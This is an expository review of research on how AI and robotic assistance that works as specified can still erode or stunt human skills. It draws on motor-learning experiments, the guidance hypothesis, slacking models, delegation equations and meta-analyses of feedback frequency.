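# When correctly functioning AI assistance erodes the human abilities it supports

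## How help that works can leave people less able

An automated assistant can do its job well and still leave its user less able to do that job alone. The assistant may be a chatbot, an autopilot, a program that marks suspicious spots on a medical image, or a robot that moves a patient's legs. Movement-training researchers have studied this problem for decades. AI researchers took it up more recently, and most of their studies cover minutes to weeks.

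Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people recruited online twelve fraction problems. One group had a chatbot that worked properly and that the researchers had supplied with each problem and its correct solution. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three further problems. People who had had the chatbot solved 57% of these, while people who had worked alone from the start solved 74%. A second, better controlled run found a smaller gap, 71% against 77%.

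*Assisted performance* is how well a person does a task with the assistant available, and *unaided performance* is how well the same person does it without the assistant. Researchers use two kinds of unaided test to measure what the person has retained. A *retention test* repeats the practised task after a delay, and a *transfer test* sets a new task that needs the same skill. The last three fraction problems measured unaided performance, but they came immediately, so they were not a retention test, and Liu and colleagues do not know whether the gap would have lasted even a few hours. Part of the gap may not reflect skill at all. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review of research on generative AI and human competence, point out that a drop right after the help disappears may reflect motivation, or people adjusting to the changed conditions.

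### Why good practice scores do not prove learning

Judging a way of practising by how well people do while they practise can be badly misleading. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) uses *learning* to mean fairly permanent changes in knowledge or behaviour that carry over to other situations, and *performance* to mean what an observer can measure during practice or just after it.

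Learning and performance can each change without the other. In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik let rats run a maze every day. One group found no food at the end until the eleventh day, and until then these rats made as many errors as rats that never got any. When the food appeared, their errors dropped at once to about the level of rats that had found food from the beginning. They had been learning the maze all along, though their scores hadn't shown it.

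People can score well while practicing and still learn little, which is a worry for anyone judging an assistant. *New Conceptualizations of Practice* (Schmidt and Bjork, 1992) describes an experiment in which participants learned the names of made-up people. Each name appeared once, and the learner then had to recall it three times. When the three recalls came back to back, participants got about 95% right during practice but only 33% half an hour later. When four or five other items came between recalls, they got about 43% right during practice and still got 41% half an hour later. A trainer who saw only the practice scores would have confidently picked the worse schedule. Learners make the same mistake, as in a study of postal workers learning a keyboard, who most liked the schedules that taught them least.

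Schmidt and Bjork explain this by separating the lasting effects of practice conditions from the temporary ones. Encouragement or constant feedback can raise a score for as long as it continues, and tiredness can lower one until the person has rested. An assistant that supplies answers produces an extreme version of a temporary rise. Schmidt and Bjork recommend waiting until the temporary effects have worn off, then testing every group under the same conditions. If one group keeps its assistant during the final test and the other has none, the test mostly measures the effect of having the assistant.

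Studies still stop short of testing what people can do once the guidance is removed. *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (2026) scored the quality of people's movements as they did manual assembly work with full, medium or no guidance. Scores with full guidance were 0.27 points higher than with medium guidance and 0.42 points higher than with none. This is encouraging for guided assembly work, but the researchers did not measure retention or transfer, so they draw no conclusion about learning.

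### Skill loss and learning shortfall

Help can leave people less able through *skill loss* or a *learning shortfall*. Skill loss is a fall in unaided performance below the person's own earlier level, typically in an expert who gets out of practice. A learning shortfall is a smaller gain in unaided performance than the person would have made with less help or none, typically in a novice who still improves.

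The invented scores below illustrate both. Four people take a test out of 100 without help, before and after three months of work.

| Person | Unaided, before | During the three months | Unaided, after | Change in unaided score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with assistant | 90 | 96 (assisted) | 80 | −10 |
| Expert without assistant | 90 | 90 | 89 | −1 |
| Novice with assistant | 30 | 92 (assisted) | 45 | +15 |
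| Novice without assistant | 30 | 50 | 60 | +30 |

The expert with the assistant lost ten points between her two tests, but she might have declined without it. The expert who worked alone lost one point, so if the two are otherwise alike, the assistant accounts for about nine of the ten. The novice with the assistant gained fifteen points, so the assistant would look like a success in a before-and-after study. Only a comparison with the novice who worked alone, who gained thirty, shows that the assisted novice gained fifteen fewer than she might have.

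*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) defines K₀ as a person's unaided capability at the start, K₁ as the same capability after a period of use, and ΔK = K₁ − K₀ as the change. Skill loss means ΔK < 0. A learning shortfall means ΔK is smaller with the assistant than without it, though both values may be positive.

Skill loss and learning shortfalls therefore need different comparisons. A researcher needs an earlier score from the same person to detect a skill loss, but detecting a learning shortfall requires knowing how the person would have done without the help, which nobody can observe directly. The usual substitute is a comparison group, ideally randomly assigned, which gives an average shortfall for the group rather than for any one learner. Researchers also need a comparison group to establish what caused a skill loss. After some hospitals introduced AI for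 colonoscopy, doctors working without it found fewer growths than before, but as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes, a before-and-after fall like this doesn't show whether the AI or some other change over the same period was responsible.

Records of AI use, however large, cannot replace either comparison. Fan uses a separate letter, Y, for immediate output, such as an essay, code or an answer. One public data set on AI use, based on more than four million conversations, contains tasks and output but neither K₀ nor K₁.

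"Expert" and "novice" describe a person's level of skill in one subject at one time. An experienced programmer who picks up an unfamiliar library is a novice in that library, so using the same assistant could weaken the skills she already has while keeping her from developing a new one.

Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, uses *deskilling* for the loss of a capability that a clinician already has and *never-skilling* for the failure to develop one. Never-skilling is the most severe form of learning shortfall. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) uses a milder-sounding term, "upskilling inhibition", for much the same thing. Greengrass also describes *mis-skilling*, in which a clinician absorbs a wrong or biased output into later reasoning. Unlike deskilling and never-skilling, mis-skilling requires an error to start from.

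### What "correctly functioning" means

An assistant functions correctly when it works as specified. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) rules define a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The specifications include every claim in the device's labelling. Correct functioning therefore excludes crashes, outages, bugs and accuracy below what the maker promised.

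An AI system can work correctly and still produce wrong outputs. One system puts a green square on the screen when it detects a possible polyp in the bowel. According to a summary of the evidence published by Innolitics, it detected 88.07% of the lesions in 150 test videos and falsely marked an average of 1.79% of frames. It therefore misses roughly one lesion in eight even when it is working properly.

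A system can work correctly and still cause harm that its specification doesn't address. Car engineers already work with this idea. The international standard ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) deals with hazards from "functional insufficiencies", including gaps in the specification itself. BSI, the British standards body, describes the standard's subject as hazardous behaviour in the absence of faults. An assistant that slowly weakens its user's abilities fits this pattern fairly well. If the maker specified speed and accuracy but not what the user should still be able to do alone, the assistant can meet its specification in full while that ability declines.

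Skill loss is easily confused with the better-known *automation bias*, which Greengrass describes as the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, or to neglect evidence against it. A doctor may overlook a problem because no alert appeared, or drop a correct judgement because the system disagreed. Automation bias causes harm in the case at hand, while the assistant is on, and only when its output is wrong. Skill loss builds up over many cases, even if every output is right, and becomes apparent when the assistant is off. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, relay the example of a second-year hospital resident who struggled to explain the reasoning in a "flawless" AI-written note, a problem that checking the note would not reveal.

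Better accuracy would leave users with fewer wrong outputs to trust, but it may do nothing to preserve their skills. It could even weaken those skills further, because people have less reason to work through a problem when the machine is nearly always right. The two harms also reinforce each other, since someone who has lost a skill is less able to notice the remaining errors.

### Three routes to a loss

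Three explanations recur in the research, and the fraction problems can illustrate all of them.

AI help can leave people with too little practice. For example, a learner may type "answer?" and copy the result without working through the problem. Riva and colleagues call this substitution of practice, and they distinguish it from handing over a task when practicing it wouldn't build any ability the person needs.

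Learners who get too much guidance during practice, such as a prompt at every step, can work through the problem but come to depend on the prompts. In movement research, this idea is called the guidance hypothesis.

A learner may do the steps without prompts but try less hard, because the assistant will catch any mistake. In *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury*, Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer (2009) raise this possibility for patients who train with robots and call it "slacking".

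Missing practice, excessive guidance and reduced effort overlap in real use, and a person who asks for answers is probably also trying less. It still helps to separate them because they call for different remedies. People who lack practice need regular turns without the assistant, while those who get too much guidance can practice just as often with fewer prompts. Neither change is sure to help someone who has stopped trying. A researcher who suspects reduced effort has to measure effort itself, for instance as energy use or time spent on a problem. Researchers can rarely tell from a final test score alone which of the three problems led to it.

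### When a loss matters

Some skills are not worth keeping. People have always handed mental work to tools, often sensibly, and Riva and colleagues do not consider this *offloading* harmful in itself.

The most obvious risk is that the tool may be unavailable when people need it. Riva and colleagues ask whether, if an assistant stopped working for a week, an organisation's teams would do as well as they did before adopting it. The problem is harder with skills that people need rarely but urgently. Schmidt and Bjork give the example of a crisis in a nuclear power plant, where key staff must carry out critical tasks that normally come up only after very long gaps. An assistant that handles routine work takes away the practice people would need for an emergency they can't predict.

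A skill also matters when somebody has to check the tool's output. The polyp detector misses one lesion in eight, and the patient depends on the doctor to spot those. Checking may not require exactly the same skill as doing the task, but a person who could never do the task will often struggle to recognise a bad result.

Sometimes the whole purpose of a task is to build a skill. A stroke patient trains with a robot in order to walk better without it. A school that sets fraction problems already has the answers and wants its pupils to learn how to find them.

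Giving up a skill for speed or accuracy may be reasonable when the tool is reliably available, its errors do little harm or are easy to catch without the skill, and no further learning depends on the skill. The usual precedent is the pocket calculator. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), fears in the 1960s that calculators would destroy pupils' basic mathematics proved unfounded. But the paper credits schools with adapting to preserve the core skills, so the calculator is a poor argument for letting such skills go. The paper also warns that the analogy may be imperfect because AI systems now perform tasks that involve judgement and interpretation.

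Liu and colleagues argue that someone who has never grasped fractions can't learn algebra, even though any calculator can handle the fractions themselves. That is a strong reason to protect a twelve-year-old's skill with fractions. Losing that skill may matter very little to an adult who finished with algebra decades ago.

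## Theories of why help reduces learning and effort

Movement researchers have the most detailed theories of how help can reduce learning, and they began by studying very simple tasks. In one task, a learner tries to move a slide along a track in exactly 550 milliseconds. After each attempt, the experimenter tells the learner the actual time, a report called *knowledge of results*. For decades, researchers found that people improved faster when they received more of these reports. But nearly all of the experiments measured people only while they were still receiving them.

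### The guidance hypothesis

In 1984 Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter reviewed this research and picked out the few experiments that had also tested people later without telling them their results. Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, describe two of them, in which some learners heard their result after every attempt and others after only one attempt in ten. Those who heard it less often made larger errors in practice but did markedly better on another day, when nobody heard their results. The comparison was flawed because everyone heard ten results in total, so the learners who heard one in ten had made a hundred attempts and the others only ten.

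The reviewers explained such reversals with an idea that researchers now call the guidance hypothesis. A report after every attempt guides the learner quickly to the right movement and keeps them there, but it also saves them from having to judge the attempt themselves. A learner who has to guess the time gradually learns what 550 milliseconds feels like from evidence such as the feel of the movement and the sound of the slide, but one who is about to hear the answer has little reason to guess. Not guessing does no harm during practice, because the next report will reveal any error. Once the reports stop, the learner can drift off target without noticing, and so can't correct the error. The hypothesis therefore predicts that frequent reports will raise scores in practice and lower them on a retention test.

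The theory doesn't treat all guidance as harmful. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite write in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* that guidance helps when people use it to reduce their errors and harms when they rely on it. This distinction is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove. If the only sign of reliance is that people did badly without the feedback, almost any result fits, because a good retention score is taken to mean that they used the feedback well. Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring error detection directly, asking learners to estimate their own time before hearing it and checking whether frequent feedback makes them worse at estimating.

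The prediction that more feedback reduces retention does not always hold. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people learning a new pattern of arm coordination from sounds retained it better with full feedback than with half as much.

Poor error detection may not be the whole explanation. Frequent feedback may also encourage many pointless corrections. A learner told that an attempt was 12 milliseconds slow will probably speed up next time, even if 12 milliseconds is within the normal variation of human arm movements. Schmidt and Shapiro also leave open whether people who get frequent feedback learn less in the first place, or learn just as much and forget it sooner.

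Physical help can also change the task. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer point out that when a robot steers an arm along a path, it changes the forces the learner has to deal with, so the learner practises a different task from the one they need. They also use training wheels to argue for assistance, because a child can start with a lot of support and progress as it shrinks. Training wheels do get a child riding, but the child doesn't practise balancing if the wheels always keep the bicycle upright.

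### Slacking as a trade-off between error and effort

People who get physical help may also stop working as hard. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer describe stroke patients who practised reaching with a robot that could take over the task. The patients let the robot do more of the work of lifting their arm. Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, defines slacking as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when movement errors are small, so people can slack without deciding to.

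Reinkensmeyer, Burdet and colleagues (2016), in *Computational neurorehabilitation*, describe people adapting to a new physical environment as minimising a cost:

V = αe² + βu²

Here e is the error, u is the effort, and α and β are positive numbers that set how much each matters. Someone lifting a weak arm alone faces a trade-off, because less effort means a lower arm and a bigger error. If a robot holds the error at zero whatever the person does, only the βu² term remains, and it is smallest when the person makes no effort.

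The cost gives the end point but not the speed. Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, use a rule that sets the muscle force on each step from the force and the error on the step before:

u(i+1) = f·u(i) − g·e(i)

The number i counts the steps. When the leg falls short, the error is negative, which adds force to the next step, and the gain g sets how much. The *forgetting factor* f is below 1, so a little of the previous force disappears at each step.

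Suppose, for illustration, that f is 0.95, the person starts with 100 units of effort, and a robot holds the error at zero. The g term drops out, and the person's effort falls by 5% with each step. After n steps the effort is 100 × 0.95ⁿ, which is 95 after one step, about 60 after ten and about 36 after twenty. The person has therefore cut their effort by nearly two-thirds in perhaps a minute of walking.

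Imperfect help has a milder effect. Suppose a person's effort falls by 5% at each step and rises by one unit for each millimetre of shortfall. A constant shortfall of 5 millimetres then holds effort at 100 units, because it replaces the 5 units lost at each step. If the robot reduces the shortfall to 2 millimetres, effort gradually falls to 40 units, where the 5% loss equals the 2 units gained. Under this rule, people keep working only if some error remains, which is why assist-as-needed robots reduce their help when errors are small.

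V alone can't produce this slow decline, because with no error its minimum is zero effort on the next step. Emken and colleagues note that the rule minimises a cost that also includes a third term, the change in effort. If we add γ(u(i+1) − u(i))² to V and hold the error at zero, the best next effort is γ/(β + γ) times the present one. This fraction corresponds to f. A value of 0.95 would mean that the cost weights changes in effort nineteen times as heavily as effort itself.

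The exact shape of the decline depends on such choices. *Generalization in Adaptation to Stable and Unstable Dynamics* derives a similar decrease from error and effort, but there every muscle activation falls by the same amount on each trial, so effort would decline in a straight line instead of levelling off.

*Motor adaptation as a greedy optimization of error and effort* (Emken et al.) describes motor adaptation as "greedy", meaning that it takes the best immediate step and ignores later ones. A patient who works harder today might walk better next month, but the process doesn't take that future benefit into account.

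The decay is useful in ordinary life. In *Learning with Slight Forgetting Optimizes Sensorimotor Transformation in Redundant Motor Systems*, a simulated network of 1,000 neurons got stuck at a suboptimal solution when its connections did not decay. Slight forgetting may be how a learner driver stops gripping the wheel so tightly. Forgetting becomes a problem when a machine hides the errors that would normally keep it from going too far.

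### What the rule assumes

Emken and colleagues tested their robot controller on ten healthy people walking on a treadmill while a force pushed one leg upwards to imitate an impairment. They say that this is not rehabilitation. The rule treats f and g as constants and leaves out tiredness, instructions and wanting to get better.

It also assumes that people keep reducing their effort, which they sometimes don't. Ganesh (2010) found that people tended to repeat a recent, suboptimal solution involuntarily, even after enough experience of the best one. Such a habit might make slacking develop more slowly, or it might keep effort low after the help ends.

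Patients may also differ in how much they slack. Casadio, Tamagnone and colleagues (2013), in *Neuromotor recovery from stroke*, modeled how nine stroke survivors progressed in robot training, with separate terms for retention between trials and the effect of assistance. Only a few, the least impaired, showed significant slacking. Perhaps people with very little strength have none to hold back, but nine patients are too few to settle that. Casadio and colleagues added that nobody had yet tested the slacking hypothesis directly in a clinical trial.

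Even if the rule is right, it describes only how effort changes, and people can reduce their effort without losing ability. When the robot is removed, errors return and the g term starts to raise effort again. Healthy walkers adapt to a new force within tens of steps, so the rule alone predicts something like a brief drop in performance. Explaining a lasting learning shortfall requires the further premise that people learn less from practice when they put less effort into it. Reinkensmeyer accepts this premise and calls engagement and effort essential for recovery through use of the limb.

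Researchers disagree about whether assistance reduces effort by lowering motivation. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* proposes that too much assistance leaves patients with too little challenge, which lowers their motivation, so they try less and improve less. In the error-and-effort rule, however, effort falls automatically. Reinkensmeyer reports that assistance can even raise motivation, because patients finally succeed at moving. A harder game or an encouraging therapist might be enough to prevent slacking if boredom causes it. But if slacking is automatic, a highly motivated patient could still slack, and the robot would have to help less.

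### Desirable difficulties and offloading

Psychologists have a comparable theory for mental tasks. Robert Bjork uses the term *desirable difficulties* for conditions that make practice harder but improve later performance. Spacing out the recalls in the experiment with made-up names had this effect because learners had to retrieve each name instead of repeating one still in mind. The theory holds that a successful but effortful retrieval strengthens memory more than an easy one. Bjork's other examples include mixing different types of problem and trying to produce an answer before seeing it. A chatbot that supplies the answer straight away removes most of these difficulties.

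The difficulty must be one the learner can overcome. A beginner who can't start a fraction problem gains little from staring at it and may learn more from a worked solution. The same solution can hinder a pupil who already knows most of the method. So the theory implies that the right amount of help usually shrinks as the learner improves, not that an assistant should refuse to help. The effect of a particular assistant is therefore hard to predict without first measuring the learner's level.

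Offloading thinking onto external aids is the closest mental equivalent of slacking. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) summarises research in which such aids improved people's immediate performance but also changed how they remembered, reasoned and divided their mental effort.

Some of the theory about movement applies directly to mental tasks. Practice scores can be misleading in both, as the experiment with names shows. The argument about error detection also seems to apply, because a student who has a chatbot check every line gets little practice at noticing when an answer looks wrong. Reading a solution is also a different task from producing one, much as following a robot's path differs from steering.

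The equations are only an analogy. Researchers can measure muscle force in newtons, but mental effort has no comparable unit, and nobody knows what an f of 0.95 per step would be per prompt. A robot and a patient share each movement, so the patient's part can shrink gradually, but a student who types "answer?" hands over the whole problem at once, usually on purpose. Slacking also depends on errors being small, whereas people may offload work to an assistant whose errors are large but hard to see. A study in which people try less with a chatbot therefore doesn't confirm the movement rule unless their effort fades from one problem to the next, and fades faster when the chatbot leaves fewer errors.

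### Models of skill over months

The movement rule covers seconds and minutes, but an experienced worker might lose a skill over months or years. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, propose two equations for this slower process. One describes human capability, H, on a scale from 0 to 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, also from 0 to 1. α and β now stand for the rates of learning and forgetting.

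The part before the minus sign represents learning, which depends on the share of tasks that people still do themselves, 1 − D, and the room left for improvement, 1 − H. Learning also depends on existing capability, because the model assumes that people build on what they already know. A small constant, ε = 0.01, allows someone with no skill to start learning. The last term represents forgetting, which grows with delegation. If people delegate everything, learning stops and capability decays exponentially.

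The other equation describes how delegation changes:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability, D̄ is the average level of delegation in society, and γ and δ set how strongly people respond to each. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others are delegating. Because of the factor D(1 − D), delegation changes slowly when people delegate almost nothing or almost everything. The social term can only increase delegation, so people take tasks back only if they outperform the AI by enough to outweigh this term.

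The two equations form a loop, because delegation weakens people and weaker people have more reason to delegate. When Park and colleagues simulated 100 people, average capability stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, then fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85 and to 0.16 at 0.90. They call this drop the enrichment paradox, after an effect in ecology where a richer food supply can destabilise predator and prey populations. Making people do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised capability at a K of 0.90 from 0.159 to 0.305, a 92% increase that still left it below a third of the maximum.

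In Park and colleagues' model, people stay stuck mainly because they keep delegating. They also argue that a complete loss would be almost irreversible even without the AI, but their equation doesn't support this. They estimate that relearning from nothing would take about 1/(αε), or 100/α when ε is 0.01, which ignores that learning speeds up as capability grows. According to their equation, with D set to zero, someone goes from nothing to half of full capability in about 4.6/α, some twenty times sooner. In their simulations, cutting ε from 0.25 to 0.01 made recovery 2.8 times slower, not 25 times slower as their formula predicts.

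### What the fitted forgetting rates show

To connect the model to real people, Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate β separately for four cases.

| Case | Loss used | Period | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' exam scores after practice with GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Doctors' detection rate after AI-assisted colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.02 per week |
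| Spatial memory and use of GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.01 per month |
| Airline pilots' situational awareness | 38% | about 240 months | 0.002 per month |

They calculated each rate as β = −ln(1 − loss)/t, where t is the length of the period. The capability equation reduces to this formula when D is 1. For colonoscopy, the rate is −ln(0.79)/12, or 0.0196 per week.

Any loss above 0% and below 100% gives some value of β, and the resulting curve passes exactly through the one data point used to calculate it. The fits therefore don't test the model. Park and colleagues concede that a fit to a single time point has zero degrees of freedom, so no data are left to check the result. They still count it in the model's favour that the same equations work in four different fields, but the equations would have worked in any field, and so would a straight line. A loss of 1.75 percentage points a week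 also reaches 21% at week 12. By week 24 the line predicts a loss of 42% and the exponential curve predicts 38%, so even one later measurement could begin to distinguish them.

Setting D to 1 also removes the learning term and leaves the delegation equation unused, so none of the four cases tests the feedback loop or the sudden collapse. The assumption is odd for colonoscopy, since the doctors were presumably still looking at the screen. If they had delegated half of the looking and learned nothing from the other half, the same fall would imply a β twice as large, so one measurement can't distinguish fast forgetting from heavy delegation.

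The rates are not comparable with one another either, because Park and colleagues measured time in sessions, weeks and months. They nevertheless treat the range from 0.002 to 0.047 as a roughly 25-fold difference in how quickly skills fade. Converted to months, the colonoscopy rate is about 0.085, more than forty times the pilots' rate. The exam rate can't be converted to months without knowing how far apart the sessions were.

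Some of the figures listed as losses in the table don't measure how much ability people lost. The students scored 17% below students who had practised without GPT-4, which is a learning shortfall, but it enters the model as forgetting. The researchers treated the pilots' 38% failure rate as a 38% fall in average ability. For GPS, they turned a correlation of −0.68 into a decline of about 30%, though a correlation doesn't measure how far anyone's memory fell.

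A fit to school mathematics scores comes closer to a real test. It covers 102 results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation with only three parameters. Two simpler types of curve matched the scores more closely but needed 16 and 30 parameters, and the model beat both on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters. For D, Park and colleagues used each country's rate of internet adoption, which is a poor stand-in for handing mathematics to a machine. Because D was supplied as data rather than calculated by the model, the fit again does not test the delegation equation. Pandemic school closures may also explain part of the decline in scores. Average scores across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by 28 points over the period, and 17 of those points were lost after 2018.

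Park and colleagues acknowledge that these data can't establish a cause. They also say that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the sudden threshold, which they call a hypothesis. Given how they obtained the rates, the evidence for them is weaker than they say.

Simulations can't measure how fast people's skills fade, because their makers choose the rate of decay. A simulation by Di Santi and Florida does show how the structure of their model affects its results. In it, a person working with an AI outperformed the better of the two working alone only after the researchers added a term for productive interaction between them. Without that term, the pair never did so, even with skill decay set to zero.

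The equations of Park and colleagues make a testable prediction that capability collapses abruptly once AI passes a certain level, whereas simpler curves show a gradual decline. To check this, researchers would need to test the same people without AI several times, knowing how much they usually delegate and varying the quality of the assistant they use between tests. If the tests continued after people stopped using the assistant, researchers could also estimate the learning rate α, which they can't do from any of the four cases.

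## Laboratory experiments on feedback and physical guidance

Researchers have tested the guidance hypothesis with similar experiments since the 1980s. Participants practise a task, usually the same number of times, but one group gets more help than another. The researchers then take the help away and test everyone under the same conditions, often about ten minutes after practice and again a day or two later.

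The later test counts for more because any temporary effects of practice should have worn off by then. The hypothesis predicts that people who had more help will do better in practice but worse in the later test, a pattern movement researchers call a *reversal effect*.

### Feedback after every attempt

Winstein and Schmidt published the classic experiment in 1990, based on Winstein's doctoral work in Schmidt's laboratory. People learned to move a lever in a particular pattern. As Schmidt and Bjork describe it, one group got feedback after every attempt. The other group did too at first, but the researchers gradually withdrew it, so this group got feedback on only half of its attempts overall. The groups did about equally well in practice, but the group with fading feedback did better in later tests, and its lead was larger after two days than after ten minutes. This is only half of the reversal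 effect, since constant feedback hadn't improved performance during practice.

Winstein and Schmidt ran a separate experiment to check whether the people with constant feedback had done worse only because they weren't used to doing without it. This time everyone got feedback on every attempt during the test, which matched the constant-feedback group's practice exactly. The fading group still did better, which is hard to explain unless they had learned more.

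Not all the results from this laboratory agreed. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer, in *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning*, cite another experiment from the same 1990 paper in which full feedback did no harm. A few years earlier, Schmidt and Shapiro had given 48 students a version of the slide task with two reversals of direction. Students who heard their time after each of 102 attempts did not do significantly worse two days later than students who heard it after every third attempt. Schmidt and Shapiro called the slight trend in favour of less feedback encouraging, and in their summary they wrote that a lower frequency "results in superior retention".

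Delaying feedback gave a clearer result than leaving it out. 72 students made 140 attempts at a one-second movement and saw their times on a graph, either after every attempt or only after each set of 5, 10 or 15. During practice, the average time was about 22 milliseconds off target for students who saw the graph after every attempt, compared with 52 for those who saw it after every 15. Ten minutes later, the groups did not differ significantly. After two days the order had reversed, with errors of about 51 milliseconds for students who had seen the graph after every attempt and 26 for those who had seen it after every 15.

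Every group eventually saw essentially the same information, so the delay itself seems to have mattered, perhaps because students had to judge their own attempts while they waited. But the difference after two days only just reached statistical significance. That difference was in how far a student's average time was from the target, while students in every group were about equally consistent from one attempt to the next.

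### What the pooled results show

The reversal effect became a textbook principle, but meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, give it much weaker support. In a 2007 meta-analysis of 40 studies by Marschall and colleagues, people who received less feedback did 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people vary) worse during practice and 0.22 better at least a day later. This is the predicted reversal, but the effect is small.

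These figures probably overstate the effect, because Marschall and colleagues had to leave out another 44 studies that didn't report enough statistics. Among studies with a late test, 15 of the 25 included confirmed the prediction, compared with only 4 of the 23 excluded. Researchers often skip the details of results that aren't significant, so a meta-analysis that needs those details will tend to include more of the successes. Three more studies with no effect would have brought the late advantage below 0.2, the threshold for a weak effect.

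Marschall and colleagues also describe how researchers have generalised too far from single results. In 1989, for example, Wulf and Schmidt reported 23 results from an experiment. Six were significant and only one of those confirmed the reversal effect, but they generalised from that one.

For *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, researchers registered their plan in advance and tried harder to recover the missing data, emailing the original authors and, where that failed, measuring the numbers off published graphs. Still, 74 articles were eligible, but they could use only 37 studies, with 1,145 people. Less feedback gave an advantage of g = 0.06 soon after practice and g = 0.21 about a day later, where g is again a difference in standard deviations. An advantage of 0.21 would put about 58% of people with less feedback above the average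 person with full feedback, compared with 50% if frequency made no difference.

The guidance hypothesis predicts this kind of growth between the two tests, but the difference between 0.06 and 0.21 was far from significant (p = 0.47). If the true effects were equal, a gap at least that large would still occur nearly half the time.

McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, covered more of the literature, with 61 papers and 2,228 people. They found no significant effect of reduced feedback during practice, soon afterwards or later. They also concluded that the experiments were severely underpowered, meaning they had too few people to have much chance of detecting a real effect.

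The 75 comparisons that McKay and colleagues pooled had about 30 people each on average, or 15 in a group. If the true advantage is 0.21, an experiment of that size has less than a one-in-ten chance of finding a significant difference. Researchers would need around 360 people in each group to find one four times out of five.

Significant results from small experiments are also inflated. With 15 people in a group, a difference has to be about 0.75 standard deviations to reach significance, more than three times the assumed true effect. If journals mainly publish significant results, readers will greatly overestimate how much feedback frequency matters. McKay (2024), in *Reporting bias not external focus*, reached a similar conclusion about the popular advice to focus on a movement's effect instead of on one's own body, finding average benefits that were small to nil.

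These results don't prove that feedback frequency makes no difference. Small experiments often miss modest effects, so their failure to find one is only weak evidence against it. The meta-analyses must also share many experiments, so two estimates of about 0.2 don't independently confirm each other.

### Differences between tasks

An average near zero could also result from opposite effects in different tasks. Marschall and colleagues found that less feedback had a late advantage of 0.55 in experiments with more than 90 practice attempts and 0.38 in simple laboratory tasks, but no consistent effect in sports. They suggest this is because players can usually see the result of a shot, so feedback from an experimenter adds little and players are less likely to depend on it.

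A golf experiment counts against this plausible explanation. In *Autonomy support and reduced feedback frequency have trivial effects on learning*, people practised putting without being able to see the result, which should have made them especially likely to depend on feedback. Yet how often they received feedback made almost no difference to their learning.

Frequent feedback can even be better for a complicated movement. Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998), in *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, had people learn slalom movements on a ski simulator. In a later test without feedback, those who had received it on every attempt did better than those who had received it on half. A beginner may have little idea what went wrong, and if so, leaving them to work it out is not much use.

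Less feedback might also help people learn one part of a movement and hinder them in learning another. *Reducing Knowledge of Results about Relative versus Absolute Timing* followed up earlier suggestions that people with less feedback learn a movement's rhythm better but its exact speed worse. An experimenter who combined rhythm and speed in one score could miss both effects.

These differences between tasks are far from certain. Marschall and colleagues looked at 20 categories, some with only a few studies, and found the predicted reversal in seven. McKay and colleagues found no feature of the experiments that significantly explained why their results varied.

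The effect of feedback may depend on how much of the answer it contains, as well as how often it comes. In *A reinforcement learning approach to gait training improves retention*, Hasson, Manczurowsky and Yen (2015) taught 32 healthy people to tilt their right foot outwards by 5 degrees at a certain moment in each step. After every step, half of them saw both the target angle and their own, so they knew which way to correct. The others saw only a phrase such as "Close" or "Far Away" and had to discover the movement themselves.

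Both groups reached a similar level in practice and kept it when the feedback first stopped. By the next day, errors had grown by 120% in the group that had seen the angles and by 32% in the group that had seen only phrases. The groups did not differ when they tried the new step on ordinary ground instead of the treadmill. The researchers had also demonstrated the movement and explained the goal to the group that saw the angles, so the difference in retention might come from those instructions as much as from the feedback.

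### Physical and visual guidance

Feedback usually comes after a movement, whereas physical guidance acts during it and can perform part of the movement for the learner. A robot that guides someone's arm might therefore be more likely to prevent learning than an experimenter who reports a time. Winstein and colleagues compared physical guidance with knowledge of results, each at a higher or lower frequency, and reported support for the guidance hypothesis, but the results of later experiments are less clear.

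Liu, Cramer and Reinkensmeyer (2006), in *Learning to perform a new movement with robotic assistance*, taught 20 healthy adults to trace a curved path in the air. Each person learned one path while holding a robot arm that moved along it, and another by watching the robot with their hands in their lap. Under both methods, they received seven demonstrations, tried the path seven times alone, and repeated this cycle nine times. Their errors fell by 30% to 40% with either method, with a slight, non-significant trend in favour of watching. Guidance doubled the number of times people moved their arm along the path, apparently without benefit. An earlier experiment also found that adding guidance to watching did not help people learn a path's shape, although it did help them reproduce the timing.

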